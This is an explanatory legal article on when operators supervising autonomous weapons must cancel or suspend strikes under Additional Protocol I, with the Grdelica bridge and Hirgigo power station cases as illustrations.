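# The duty to intervene when an autonomous weapon under human supervision threatens civilian infrastructure

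## What is an autonomous weapon with an operator in the loop?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human input. Many such weapons still give a human operator a screen, a data link and some way of stopping the strike. Suppose one is approaching an electricity substation that powers a military base, a hospital and the pumps that supply a town with water. The operator can still call it off, but may have only a few minutes or a few seconds to do so. The law of armed conflict requires those running an attack to stop it once it appears unlawful. This rule is in Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies the rules on attacks in international armed conflicts. How it applies to the operator depends partly on what the weapon does by itself and what it leaves to the human.

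### Selecting and engaging

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage (apply force to) one or more targets without human intervention after activation. Once a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or electromagnetic signals. The system compares those readings with a "target profile", a generalised description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes when they match. The user therefore does not know in advance which object the weapon will hit, or exactly where and when. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence, and the ICRC considers a landmine a crude example.

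American policy uses nearly the same words. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The full definition, reprinted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them. A weapon is therefore autonomous if it can strike without the operator, even when the operator is watching and can abort the strike.

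Both definitions rest on the verb "select", whose meaning is less settled than it looks. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) points out that the human and the machine each do part of the selecting. The operator picks a category, such as armoured vehicles of a certain type, and the weapon then finds a member of that category. If "selection" covers both steps, no existing weapon selects targets entirely by itself. If it covers only the second, the definition leaves out the operator's part. States negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have before them a working definition that adds a third verb. The June 2026 version, which Sari quotes, refers to systems that "identify, select, and engage" a target. Sari would instead emphasise how the operator and the system divide the work. That approach is more useful for a question about intervention,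 because an operator can correct only what this division leaves under their control.

The American directive may also change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. US senator Ruben Gallego dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask about safeguards against any revision that would limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

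### Approval, veto and no further say

An operator can have one of three relationships to a weapon in flight, most simply distinguished by what happens if the operator does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the operator can do | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Authorise or refuse each strike | The weapon does not strike |
| Veto | Watch the weapon and stop it | The weapon strikes |
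| No further say | Nothing after launch | The weapon strikes |

Academic writers often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". Here "in the loop" covers both, because in both a human can still decide the outcome. The difference still matters when the operator is distracted, overloaded or disconnected, because the strike then does not go ahead under the first arrangement but does under the second.

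The Pentagon's official terms divide these weapons slightly differently. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, only roughly matches approval to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons and veto to its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and the operator need not approve each strike on a group. The article gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a particular tank formation spotted by reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt down the tanks one by one, based on an operator's selection of a formation that no longer exists.

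American policy does not require a human in the loop either, though many people believe it does (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The Department of Defense asks instead that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the setting.

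A single weapon can move between the three arrangements, sometimes because the operator or the unit's procedures make the change. The directive refers to weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The American company Anduril says its Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate in swarms, and it has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", meaning one who can veto an attack. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final decision on each engagement. The requirement for approval therefore comes from procedure, since the hardware would work with only a veto. A change in standing orders could remove that requirement without any modification to the drone.

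The other route is the loss of the data link through jamming, terrain or distance. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive on), could keep pursuing a target the operator had chosen even after the connection failed. In an older version of its directive, since cancelled, the Pentagon required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform, if it lost communications, should not select and engage targets that no authorised operator had previously selected.

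That rule kept the human in charge of choosing the target but did not ensure that anyone could call off the strike. If an operator selects the substation and the link then drops, nobody can stop the weapon when an ambulance convoy pulls up beside the fence. The weapon is still only semi-autonomous under the American definitions, because a human picked the target. A supervised air defence gun is fully autonomous under the same definitions, yet it may have an operator sitting beside it who can halt it at once. The legal label for a weapon's autonomy is therefore a poor guide to whether an operator can intervene.

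### Software that recommends targets

Much of the automation now entering warfare applies no force. Decision-support systems, for example, are programs that sift intelligence and produce assessments, predictions or recommended targets for a human to consider. The ICRC excludes them from its definition of autonomous weapons. Sari explains that an autonomous weapon engages the target directly and is therefore subject to the rules on weapons, while decision-support software informs someone else's decision to use violence. He adds that a headquarters can use far more computing power and information than a drone can carry, so weapons are likely to perform only the last steps of target selection, such as matching an object to a profile, after people and other systems have done the earlier ones.

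*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, disputes the conventional distinction between decision-support software and autonomous weapons. It argues that the software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The argument has force where a recommendation passes to a weapon with almost no time for human thought. But the broader definition would obscure a difference in the operator's position. With decision-support software, a person must still order an attack, and the characteristic error is to accept a bad recommendation. An operator holding a veto over a weapon in flight faces an attack already under way. Both problems arise in the approval arrangement, where a drone proposes a target and attacks once the operator consents.

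### What armed forces have fielded

The oldest examples in wide service are defensive guns. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships against missiles and aircraft, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. According to Sari, it searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks threats, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target, with no operator input during the cycle. The Dutch Goalkeeper and the German MANTIS are similar systems. The ICRC reports that human supervisors can cancel or suspend the fire of such guns. It also reports that operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, that many stay fixed in one place, and that most operate only where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. Mines are the large exception and have long killed civilians.

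Under the 2023 US directive, supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by engaging objects rather than people need no special approval from senior officials. A supervised autonomous weapon built to attack an enemy's substation would not be exempt, and senior officials would have to approve it twice, before formal development and again before fielding.

Loitering munitions use autonomy offensively. The Israeli Harpy, from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar emissions and attacks their source. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Its narrow target profile makes it a comparatively easy case, since civilian buildings do not normally emit signals like those of an air defence radar.

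Drones that recognise targets through onboard cameras are harder to classify, because outsiders seldom know how their users have set them. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence said could perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. This claim comes from Russia's enemy, and Just Security presents it as a report rather than an established fact. A 2021 United Nations report on the civil war in Libya described Turkish Kargu-2 drones hunting down logistics convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that US forces currently have no authority to deploy fully autonomous weapons for offence.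 The Pentagon has not said this directly, but Just Security found no reports to the contrary.

### Strikes on energy and transport

The existence of such weapons does not show that anyone has used them against power stations, railways or bridges. The ICRC describes their typical targets as missiles, radars and warships. The cases in Just Security come a little closer to transport, and include the Libyan convoys and Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid of June 2025 in which small drones struck airfields deep inside Russia. Operators in that raid chose the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then adjust their flight after losing the radio signal, pick out and rank targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. The raid is a documented case of machines completing a strike on fixed installations chosen by humans, but those installations were military air bases.

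Neither work reports an autonomous strike on a power plant, a dam or a railway, but neither was intended to count such strikes, so the absence doesn't show that none has occurred. Russia's drone campaign against Ukraine's power grid, under way since 2022, does not by itself provide an example. A drone that flies to coordinates entered before launch is autonomous only in navigation, and the ICRC's definition excludes it because a human chose the target. To establish that a given strike on a substation was autonomous, an investigator would have to learn what mode the weapon was in and whether its link was working at the end. The investigator may be able to identify the camera and the processor from the wreckage and still not be able to determine either.

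The direction of change is better documented. The ICRC sees militaries widening the range of targets and situations in which they use autonomous weapons, and Sari expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places.

### The rules on attacks

Additional Protocol I defines an attack as any act of violence against the enemy, whether in offence or defence, so a strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack. It is less clear when the attack begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, the last point at which the weapon needs a human, though it acknowledges that views differ. On the ICRC's view, commanders must therefore satisfy themselves before activation that every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period of its operation, will be lawful. Sari argues that at least one of the legal checks, verifying the target, cannot be complete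 at activation because nobody has yet identified the particular object to be struck. On his reasoning, the duty to verify continues while the weapon is searching, so the period after launch, and any power the operator still has during it, matter legally in their own right.

The first rule, distinction, allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank or a warship qualifies by nature, but a substation is a civilian object that becomes a military objective only while it serves the enemy's forces in a way that meets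 both conditions. It can lose that status again when the base it feeds closes down or switches to its own generators. Infrastructure that serves both armed forces and civilians is often called "dual-use", but the law has no such category and treats the substation at any given moment as either a military objective or a civilian object.

An autonomous weapon's sensor can recognise transformers and pylons, but it cannot tell whether an army depends on them, because they look the same either way. The ICRC finds the risk of an unlawful attack highest for objects that qualify as military objectives by location, purpose or use, because their contribution to the fighting can change quickly and the signs of that contribution do not fit a standard profile. An operator may know that the base has closed, which the weapon's camera cannot show.

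Even if the substation is a lawful target, the proportionality rule forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This judgement is based on what the people responsible could reasonably foresee before the attack, including indirect or "reverberating" effects such as deaths in a hospital that has lost power.

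Precautions in attack put these two rules into practice. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and to choose means and methods that reduce harm to civilians. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is also a precaution. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations.

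Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and France are parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States, Pakistan and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. The makers of several of the weapons described above, including the Phalanx, the Altius, the Harpy and the Kargu-2, are based in countries that the treaty does not bind. Those countries are still subject to customary law, which binds states because they generally follow its rules and accept them as law. The ICRC's study of custom lists distinction, proportionality and precautions among those rules, and they apply in civil wars such as Libya's as well as in wars between states. The US Department of Defense also orders anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to comply with the law of war. A state outside the treaty can still dispute whether a particular detail of the text has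 become custom. One such detail, which matters a good deal for substations and bridges, is the rule that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is presumed civilian in case of doubt.

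## When does the law require an attack to be stopped?

Much of the disagreement about the duty to cancel or suspend an attack comes from the wording of the single clause in Article 57 that establishes it. Article 57(2)(a) sets out what "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do beforehand. Under point (b), "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended" if any of three facts "becomes apparent". The clause does not specify who must act or how clear the problem has to be. It also does not contain the word "feasible", which limits the duty to verify targets.

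### Three grounds for stopping

The first ground for stopping an attack is that the target is not a military objective. If an operator learns while the weapon is in flight that the substation no longer serves the base, the operator must stop the strike, no matter how few civilians it would hurt.

The second ground is special protection, which covers hospitals and cultural property, among other things. Additional Protocol I extends it to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. It can protect these even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. An operator may therefore have to stop an attack on a dam that enemy forces are using.

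The third ground applies when the target is lawful. The operator must stop the attack if it may now be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Both the expected harm and the advantage can change after launch. A bus may have parked beside the fence, or the enemy may have moved most of its equipment elsewhere, so that destroying the transformers would achieve much less. Deaths that follow from a power cut also count, though lawyers disagree about how indirect a death can be and still count.

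An operator who supervises several weapons also needs to know which strikes to assess together. Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and several other states hold that the military advantage must come from the attack "as a whole" and not from isolated parts of it. The ICRC accepts this for concerted strikes, such as loitering munitions sent against radars as part of an assault on an air defence system, provided that the larger attack is a finite event with defined limits. Unconnected strikes must each be justified separately. The ICRC also treats each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack. On that view, an operator might have to stop one drone in a group and let the others continue.

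States outside the treaty are bound by customary law. *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) sets out the customary rules on precautions. Rule 19 requires each party to a conflict to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack if the target is not military or the attack would cause excessive harm. It omits the treaty's third ground, that the target has special protection. This omission matters little for hospitals, which other customary rules protect. It could matter more for dams, because states still dispute how much special protection dams have outside the treaty.

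Sassòli and Quintin (2014), in *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare*, nonetheless regard the customary rules on precautions as substantially the same as the treaty's. They note that a 1976 US Air Force pamphlet reproduced nearly all the rules of the future Protocol word for word. They also cite the experts who drafted a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare. These experts took a stricter view of custom than the ICRC's study, but still concluded that the rules on precautions apply in civil wars, apart from one rule that concerns neutral states.

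### What "becomes apparent" means

The word "becomes" covers both a change in the facts and the discovery of a mistake. According to a commentary that Sari cites on the 1973 draft of the treaty, the drafters dealt separately with the people who launch an attack because observations made at the planning stage might prove partly wrong, and circumstances might have changed profoundly since then.

The law is less clear about how sure the operator must be. The closest guidance comes from the standards that states apply to doubt before an attack, which differ considerably. Under British doctrine, a possible target gets the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". Norway's test is whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". American forces need an honest belief held in good faith, which excludes "mere speculation".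 The Harvard manual sets no percentage; its test is whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold back. Sari, who collects these positions, thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage at stake and the danger of a wrong identification.

If these standards carry over to an attack in progress, two operators looking at the same blurred shape beside the substation could have different duties under their national manuals. Neither would have to be certain that the strike was unlawful before the duty to stop it applied, since operators would seldom be certain until after the explosion.

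Judges and investigators assess the decision by what the attacker could have known at the time. Britain recorded this understanding when it ratified the treaty, referring to information from all sources "reasonably available" to those responsible. That can include more than the picture on the operator's screen. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) assigns responsibility to the whole chain of people behind an attack. Intelligence services are responsible for unreliable information, and those who decide on the attack are responsible for bad decisions made through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. If an intelligence officer knows that the base has closed and tells nobody, the operator may have a good defence, but the armed force as a whole does not obviously have one.

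### Cancelling, suspending and feasibility

Article 57 does not define "cancelled" or "suspended". In ordinary usage, cancelling ends the attack and suspending pauses it until the obstacle has gone or somebody has resolved the doubt. Attackers should suspend an attack on a substation if an ambulance convoy is passing it, and cancel the attack if they discover that the substation serves only a hospital. The type of weapon limits the choice. A loitering munition can keep circling while its fuel or battery lasts, but the operator of a missile in its final dive can at best divert or disarm it. After a suspension, the attackers need to check the target and its surroundings again, because the earlier assessment may no longer hold.

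"Feasible" in Rule 19 clearly covers physical ability, so an operator does not break the rule by failing to recall a bomb that cannot be recalled. The rule is less clear on whether an operator who can stop a strike may weigh the military disadvantage of stopping it. The ICRC's online casebook describes feasibility as the main controversy over precautions, and it lists the importance and urgency of destroying the target among the relevant factors.

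There is little room for such weighing here, however. Once the target is plainly civilian or the expected harm plainly excessive, other rules forbid the attack outright and make no exception for feasibility. The word "feasible" therefore excuses someone who cannot stop the weapon, but it is hard to see how it could excuse someone who could stop it and preferred to hit the target. This reading also brings Rule 19 closer to the treaty, since few lawyers would read the treaty's unqualified "shall" as requiring the impossible.

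In the ICRC's view, using an autonomous weapon does not in itself justify omitting a precaution that another weapon or method would have made feasible. If a weapon selects and strikes targets too quickly for a human to intervene, and the attacker had a suitable slower weapon available, the rules on precautions may require using the slower one. Whether the law also requires every autonomous weapon to be stoppable is disputed.

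### Who must act

At the 1974–1977 conference that drafted the treaty, Switzerland and Austria argued that the obligations in Article 57(2) could realistically apply only to the higher levels of command. Switzerland entered a reservation to that paragraph when it ratified in 1982 and withdrew it in 2005. According to Sari, state practice now mostly rejects limiting these obligations by rank. Under the British manual of 2004, responsibility for precautions extends from commanders-in-chief down to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative". The test is whether the person has any discretion in how to carry out the attack.

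The argument for including the person at the controls is even stronger for the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Point (b) omits the phrase "those who plan or decide" and is meant to deal with facts that emerge after planning, which often only the people carrying out the attack can see. The British manual therefore requires even people who have no discretion and merely carry out orders to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be a military objective or the attack becomes disproportionate.

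Sassòli and Quintin assign the duty to whoever has the practical possibility of stopping the attack. On that test, an operator with a working abort button has the duty whatever their rank, while a general without a link to the weapon can fulfil it only by reaching someone who has one. On ratification, Britain limited the duty to those with both "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend. If standing orders reserve the decision to abort for a commander, an operator who sees a school bus at the substation and cannot reach the commander in time has the practical possibility but arguably not the authority. The British wording may then leave nobody with the duty when the attack needs to be stopped, which seems a poor result for a rule meant to deal with late changes. This also gives armed forces a reason to delegate authority to whoever holds the controls.

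The operator's legal position also depends on whether they must approve each strike or can only veto it. An operator who must approve a strike is deciding upon an attack in the ordinary sense of the words, so Article 57(2)(a) applies to them directly. They must do everything feasible to verify the target and must refrain from approving a strike likely to cause excessive harm. If the operator can only veto, the strike will happen unless they prevent it. Article 57(2)(b) fits that position most naturally, but it does not specify how hard they must look for a reason to use the veto.

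### Must the operator keep watch?

On a narrow reading of point (b), the operator only has to react. A fact "becomes apparent" when it comes to someone's notice, and the clause does not require anyone to look for it. The drafters did impose that duty on planners, who must "do everything feasible to verify" their targets, but they did not repeat those words here. There is also a practical argument for this reading, since a pilot under fire has to fly the aircraft and watch for missiles, and a rule requiring constant study of the target could be impossible to follow.

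The ICRC takes the wider view that those responsible must collect and analyse information up to the launch of an attack "and, to the extent feasible, during the conduct of the attack". It cites the duty to cancel or suspend an attack as evidence that precautions continue after launch, and infers that instructions issued in advance are never enough by themselves.

Article 57(1) also supports the wider view, because it requires "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck give the same requirement as Rule 15 of customary law. Quéguiner argues that the requirement has force of its own, although lawyers often treat it as a preamble. His reason is that the later paragraphs deal only with attacks, whereas "military operations" include troop movements, manoeuvres and withdrawals, so the duty of constant care must be able to create obligations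 that those paragraphs do not. He also argues that if time passes between the decision and the attack, the attackers must update their information to check that the target's character has not changed.

National manuals also require attackers to keep reviewing their targets, but they mostly concern the period before launch and do not settle what a supervisor must do in the last minute of a drone's flight. The British manual requires constant review of target lists as new information arrives, and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation has moved on. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, as Sari reports them, attackers must continue to verify an object after it has been placed on an approved target list. They must keep the intelligence current and reassess the target until they strike it.

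The wider view is still more persuasive. It would be odd if the duty of constant care lapsed at launch, just as the danger to civilians became real. The narrow reading would also reward inattention, since an operator who looked away from the screen would have fewer duties than one who watched. The practical objection can be met because the duty covers only what is "feasible". An operator with a live picture and no other task can be expected to watch it, but one supervising twenty weapons at once can be expected to watch less closely. In the second case, there is also a question of whether the commander should have given one person twenty weapons.

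### Before activation or after

The duty to watch grows if some of the original legal checks are unfinished when the weapon launches. The ICRC and Sari disagree about whether these checks can be left unfinished at launch.

The ICRC holds that only human beings may determine whether an attack is lawful, so it demands that users assess every possible strike before activating the weapon. Their assessment must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and the strike. The ICRC finds a precedent in the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

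Few uses could pass this test without tight limits on the kind of target, the area and the time. The ICRC considers it difficult, if not impossible, to ensure that an autonomous weapon will hit only military objectives unless its targets are military by nature, like tanks and radars. A commander who sent such a weapon to search a province for substations would almost certainly fail the test.

Sari objects that this standard misdescribes the duty to verify targets, which he divides into four tasks. Attackers must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one they assessed. He calls the last task "individuation". It has to be done for each object rather than for a category, because an attacker who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives still has to establish whether the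 sensor has detected a launcher or a lorry.

The ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. It did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls as a defence. The court looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

Neither individuation nor the proportionality assessment can be done until the machine has chosen an object, because nobody can estimate the harm around a target, or the advantage of destroying it, without knowing what the target is. Sari concludes that the ICRC's position leads to a dilemma. If humans must finish every legal assessment before activation, and one of those assessments cannot be finished by then, no autonomous weapon could ever be used lawfully. Some scholars accept that result, but the ICRC and most states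 do not. Sari would instead drop the premise that machines may never perform any part of a legal assessment.

The ICRC could reply that its standard does not require anyone to identify the target in advance, only to ensure that whatever triggers the weapon will be a lawful target. This reply is plausible for a warship on the open sea. It is much weaker on land among civilians, but the ICRC would forbid the use of autonomous weapons there anyway. Part of the disagreement also comes from different views of when an attack begins. Scholars have placed the start at the weapon's activation, at its first match with a target profile, or at the release of force against a selected target.

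The two positions imply different jobs for the supervising operator. On the ICRC's view, the commander should have ruled out every unlawful strike beforehand, so the operator mainly guards against malfunctions and unforeseeable changes. The ICRC still calls for weapons that let the user monitor events and deactivate the system in time. On Sari's view, some of the duties in Article 57(2)(a) still have to be fulfilled after launch, and he describes three ways to do this. The weapon can send what it detects to a human who makes the assessment, though this is slower. It can make the assessment itself, although present systems lack the judgement that proportionality requires. Or its makers can program it to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This would rule out many useful strikes, and it would be harder to do for risks to civilian buildings than for risks to people.

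An operator in the first of these roles is completing a verification, so they must actively look for evidence about the target even if the narrow reading of "becomes apparent" is correct. But Sari does not require an operator in every case. Where people can verify targets more reliably than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible calls for their involvement, other things being equal. If waiting for them would lose the military advantage, he would allow the machine to do all the verifying, provided it meets the required standard of certainty and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

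He works this out for two weapons. The Harpy flies to an area set before launch and can search it for about two and a half hours, comparing radar emissions with a library of hostile signatures. Lawyers and planners have already classified radars with those signatures as military objectives, and the weapon identifies its target by the same emission that defines the category. The Harpy dives as soon as it has a match and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. A supervisor could add almost nothing to the identification and would have almost no time to do so. The match does not show whether a family is sheltering beside the radar. Under either theory, that family's protection depends mostly on where and when the commander sends the weapon.

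The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise targets by camera, leaves more for a human to do. In its standard use, a pilot assigns a particular target to each bomb before release. Rafael, its maker, lets the user set the policy on whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find that target. Sari imagines a more autonomous version that searches an area for air defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks those it finds and tracks the one it chooses until impact. It would recognise them by learned visual features, which are proxies for the legally relevant facts and may be wrong. An operator who could watch between detection and impact would therefore have a reason to check the weapon's choice and some opportunity to do so.

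The difference is clearer with power stations and bridges. If a pilot assigns the bomb a specific substation, people can do most of the verification before release and then watch for changes. If the bomb can switch to a second substation when cloud hides the first, nobody may have checked whether the second serves the enemy. An operator who knows the local grid would have to determine this before impact or stop the strike.

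### The Grdelica railway bridge

NATO's 1999 attack on a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia shows how these rules work when events move quickly, although a human guided the weapons throughout. On 12 April, during the air campaign against Yugoslavia, an aircraft launched two guided bombs at the bridge. Both hit a passenger train that was crossing it, killing at least ten people and injuring at least fifteen.

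General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, explained the next day that the pilot had launched the bomb from many miles away and was concentrating on his aiming point on the screen. Less than a second before impact, he saw a flash of movement, which was the train, too late to divert the bomb. He then realised that the bridge was still standing and believed he still had to accomplish his mission, so he circled back and aimed at its other end. Smoke and cloud covered the bridge as the second bomb approached, and the first explosion had pushed the train forward into the new impact area.

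The ICTY Prosecutor set up a committee to review the bombing campaign, and its final report appeared in June 2000. The committee accepted that the bridge was a legitimate military objective and that the crew had not deliberately targeted the train. Ekkehard Wenz, a German, had argued in a technical study that NATO's cockpit video ran faster than the real events, so the crew had more time than Clark suggested. The committee replied that even by Wenz's figures, the person controlling the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react, in a fast aircraft and with other tasks to perform. It found insufficient basis to investigate the first bomb.

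That conclusion is easy to defend on the narrow reading of the duty. By the time the train became apparent, it was too late to do anything, and neither the treaty nor Rule 19 requires the impossible. The wider reading also raises the question of whether someone other than the person watching the aiming point should have been watching the line. Elsewhere in its report, the committee stated that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly during operations.

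The committee's members disagreed about whether the crew had acted with an element of recklessness in releasing the second bomb, but they agreed that the Prosecutor should not open an investigation. They applied a test for criminal inquiries, which is stricter than the test for a breach of Article 57, so their report does not settle whether the second strike breached the duty to cancel or suspend an attack.

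There is a good case that the law required the crew to stop before launching again. By then they knew that a passenger train was on or beside the bridge and that they had hit it, and they had time to fly a circuit before the second launch. Amnesty International argued in 2000 that they should have broken off the attack. In the crew's defence, they aimed at the end of the bridge away from the train and may have expected to miss the train. But the bridge was only an estimated 50 metres long, and smoke hid where the damaged carriages had come to rest. Under the law, the crew could have suspended the attack instead of cancelling it, and the bridge would still have been there when the smoke cleared. In the statement that the committee reprinted, Clark gave the mission as the reason for going back, but did not explain why the bridge had to be destroyed that morning.

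## When does harm from damaged infrastructure make an attack unlawful?

The passengers at Grdelica died in the explosions, but when bombs disable a power station or a waterworks, many of the people harmed may live far away and fall ill days or weeks later. An operator deciding whether to stop such a strike has to consider whether the installation still helps the enemy's forces and how its loss would affect civilians.

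### How infrastructure becomes a military objective

A tank is a military objective by nature, but most infrastructure can become one only through its location, purpose or use. In the ICRC's examples, a hill can qualify through its location, a hotel through its present use if it temporarily houses troops, and a bridge through its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it. Purpose here means the enemy's intended future use.

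Whether an object is a military objective can change within hours. If an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to carry soldiers to the front, the ICRC considers the vehicle a military objective only while it is used that way. By the same reasoning, a water plant that supplies a barracks loses its military value when the troops leave, and a bridge loses it once the front is too far away for any army to need the crossing.

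A refinery that makes diesel for tanks contributes directly to the fighting, but there is disagreement over whether one that contributes only export revenue is a military objective. American doctrine also counts objects that sustain the enemy's ability to wage war as military objectives, which can include oil exports. Many other states and scholars require a closer link to military action. An operator who learned during an attack that a refinery supplied only foreign customers would have to stop under the narrower view, but perhaps not under the American one.

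### Why the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to objectives by nature

A power station looks the same whoever uses its electricity, so evidence about its customers has to come from grid maps, intercepted messages or informants. Purpose is even harder to establish, because it depends on what the enemy intends.

The ICRC illustrates the problem with two imaginary weapons. One attacks a type of enemy submarine that it identifies by sonar signature, shape and direction of travel. It is unlikely to mistake a merchant ship for its target. The other attacks utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, and could easily hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

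The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature. The legal status of such objects is less likely to change between activation and strike. The limit would also match present practice, and the ICRC expects it to work best if states agree on it before they develop weapons for other targets.

The ICRC wants both human supervision and the limit on targets. A state might object that a well-informed operator could supply the context the sensors lack. The ICRC's caution is easiest to defend where one person watches many weapons. But its proposal would not cover a drone that merely flies to a power station chosen by a commander. Only the general rules on attacks restrain such an attack.

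### The Hirgigo power station

One ruling on those general rules shows how little an installation may have to contribute before it becomes a lawful target. On 28 May 2000, near the end of the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, two Ethiopian jets dropped seven bombs on a new power station at Hirgigo, about ten kilometres from the Eritrean port of Massawa. The plant was still being tested and had supplied power only briefly. After the war, the two governments took their claims to the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission for arbitration. Its *Partial Award*, issued in December 2005, found the attack lawful by a majority.

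Ethiopia first claimed that its pilots had obtained permission in flight to switch targets and had aimed at anti-aircraft missiles inside the plant's perimeter. The Commission found this unproven. Eritrea's anti-aircraft guns were near the plant, not on its site, all seven bombs fell on the plant, and the jets were already turning away when anti-aircraft fire began. The Commission then had to decide whether the power station itself was a military objective.

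The majority considered that power stations usually qualify as military objectives, because a state at war needs electricity for communications, transport and industry. It made an exception for stations that attackers know, or should know, are separate from the general grid and supply only hospitals or other uses with no effect on the war. Eritrea argued that its forces had their own generators and that its defence ministry used at most 4% of the country's non-military power supply. This did not persuade the majority, which considered the plant's future use. Hirgigo was due to replace an ageing station that powered Massawa, which had a naval base.

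The majority also had to find a definite military advantage. It judged that advantage in the context of the whole war and counted Eritrea's economic loss as part of it, because the loss put pressure on Eritrea to stop fighting.

The Commission's president, Hans van Houtte, disagreed in a separate opinion. He wrote that an object is military only if it contributes effectively to military action in the actual situation, and that economic damage or a better chance of negotiations does not make it so. He placed the burden of proof on the attacker and found Ethiopia's general claim about cutting power to military offices in Massawa too vague. He noted that Ethiopia had bombed neither the port nor the old power station that actually served it.

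Van Houtte's argument about economic pressure is stronger than the majority's, which is circular. The majority wrote that economic losses are a lawful means of gaining a military advantage when they result from attacks on military objectives, but an object is a military objective only if destroying it offers such an advantage. Andemariam, Tesfalidet and Affa (2025) also criticize the ruling in *Critiquing the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission’s Interpretation of the Rules*. They open with a remark from a 2005 expert meeting that the definition of a military objective is uncontroversial but its application is disputed.

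Under the majority's approach, an operator who discovered that a power station was not yet regularly supplying power would not have to stop the attack for that reason. Under van Houtte's approach, the operator would need specific evidence that the plant was going to help enemy forces in order to continue.

### Food and water

Article 54 of Additional Protocol I gives extra protection to objects that civilians need to survive, such as food, crops, livestock, drinking water installations and irrigation works. It prohibits attacking them for the specific purpose of denying their sustenance value to civilians or the enemy. The text does not mention electricity, but its list is not exhaustive, so a lawyer could argue that the article covers a power station that runs a city's water pumps.

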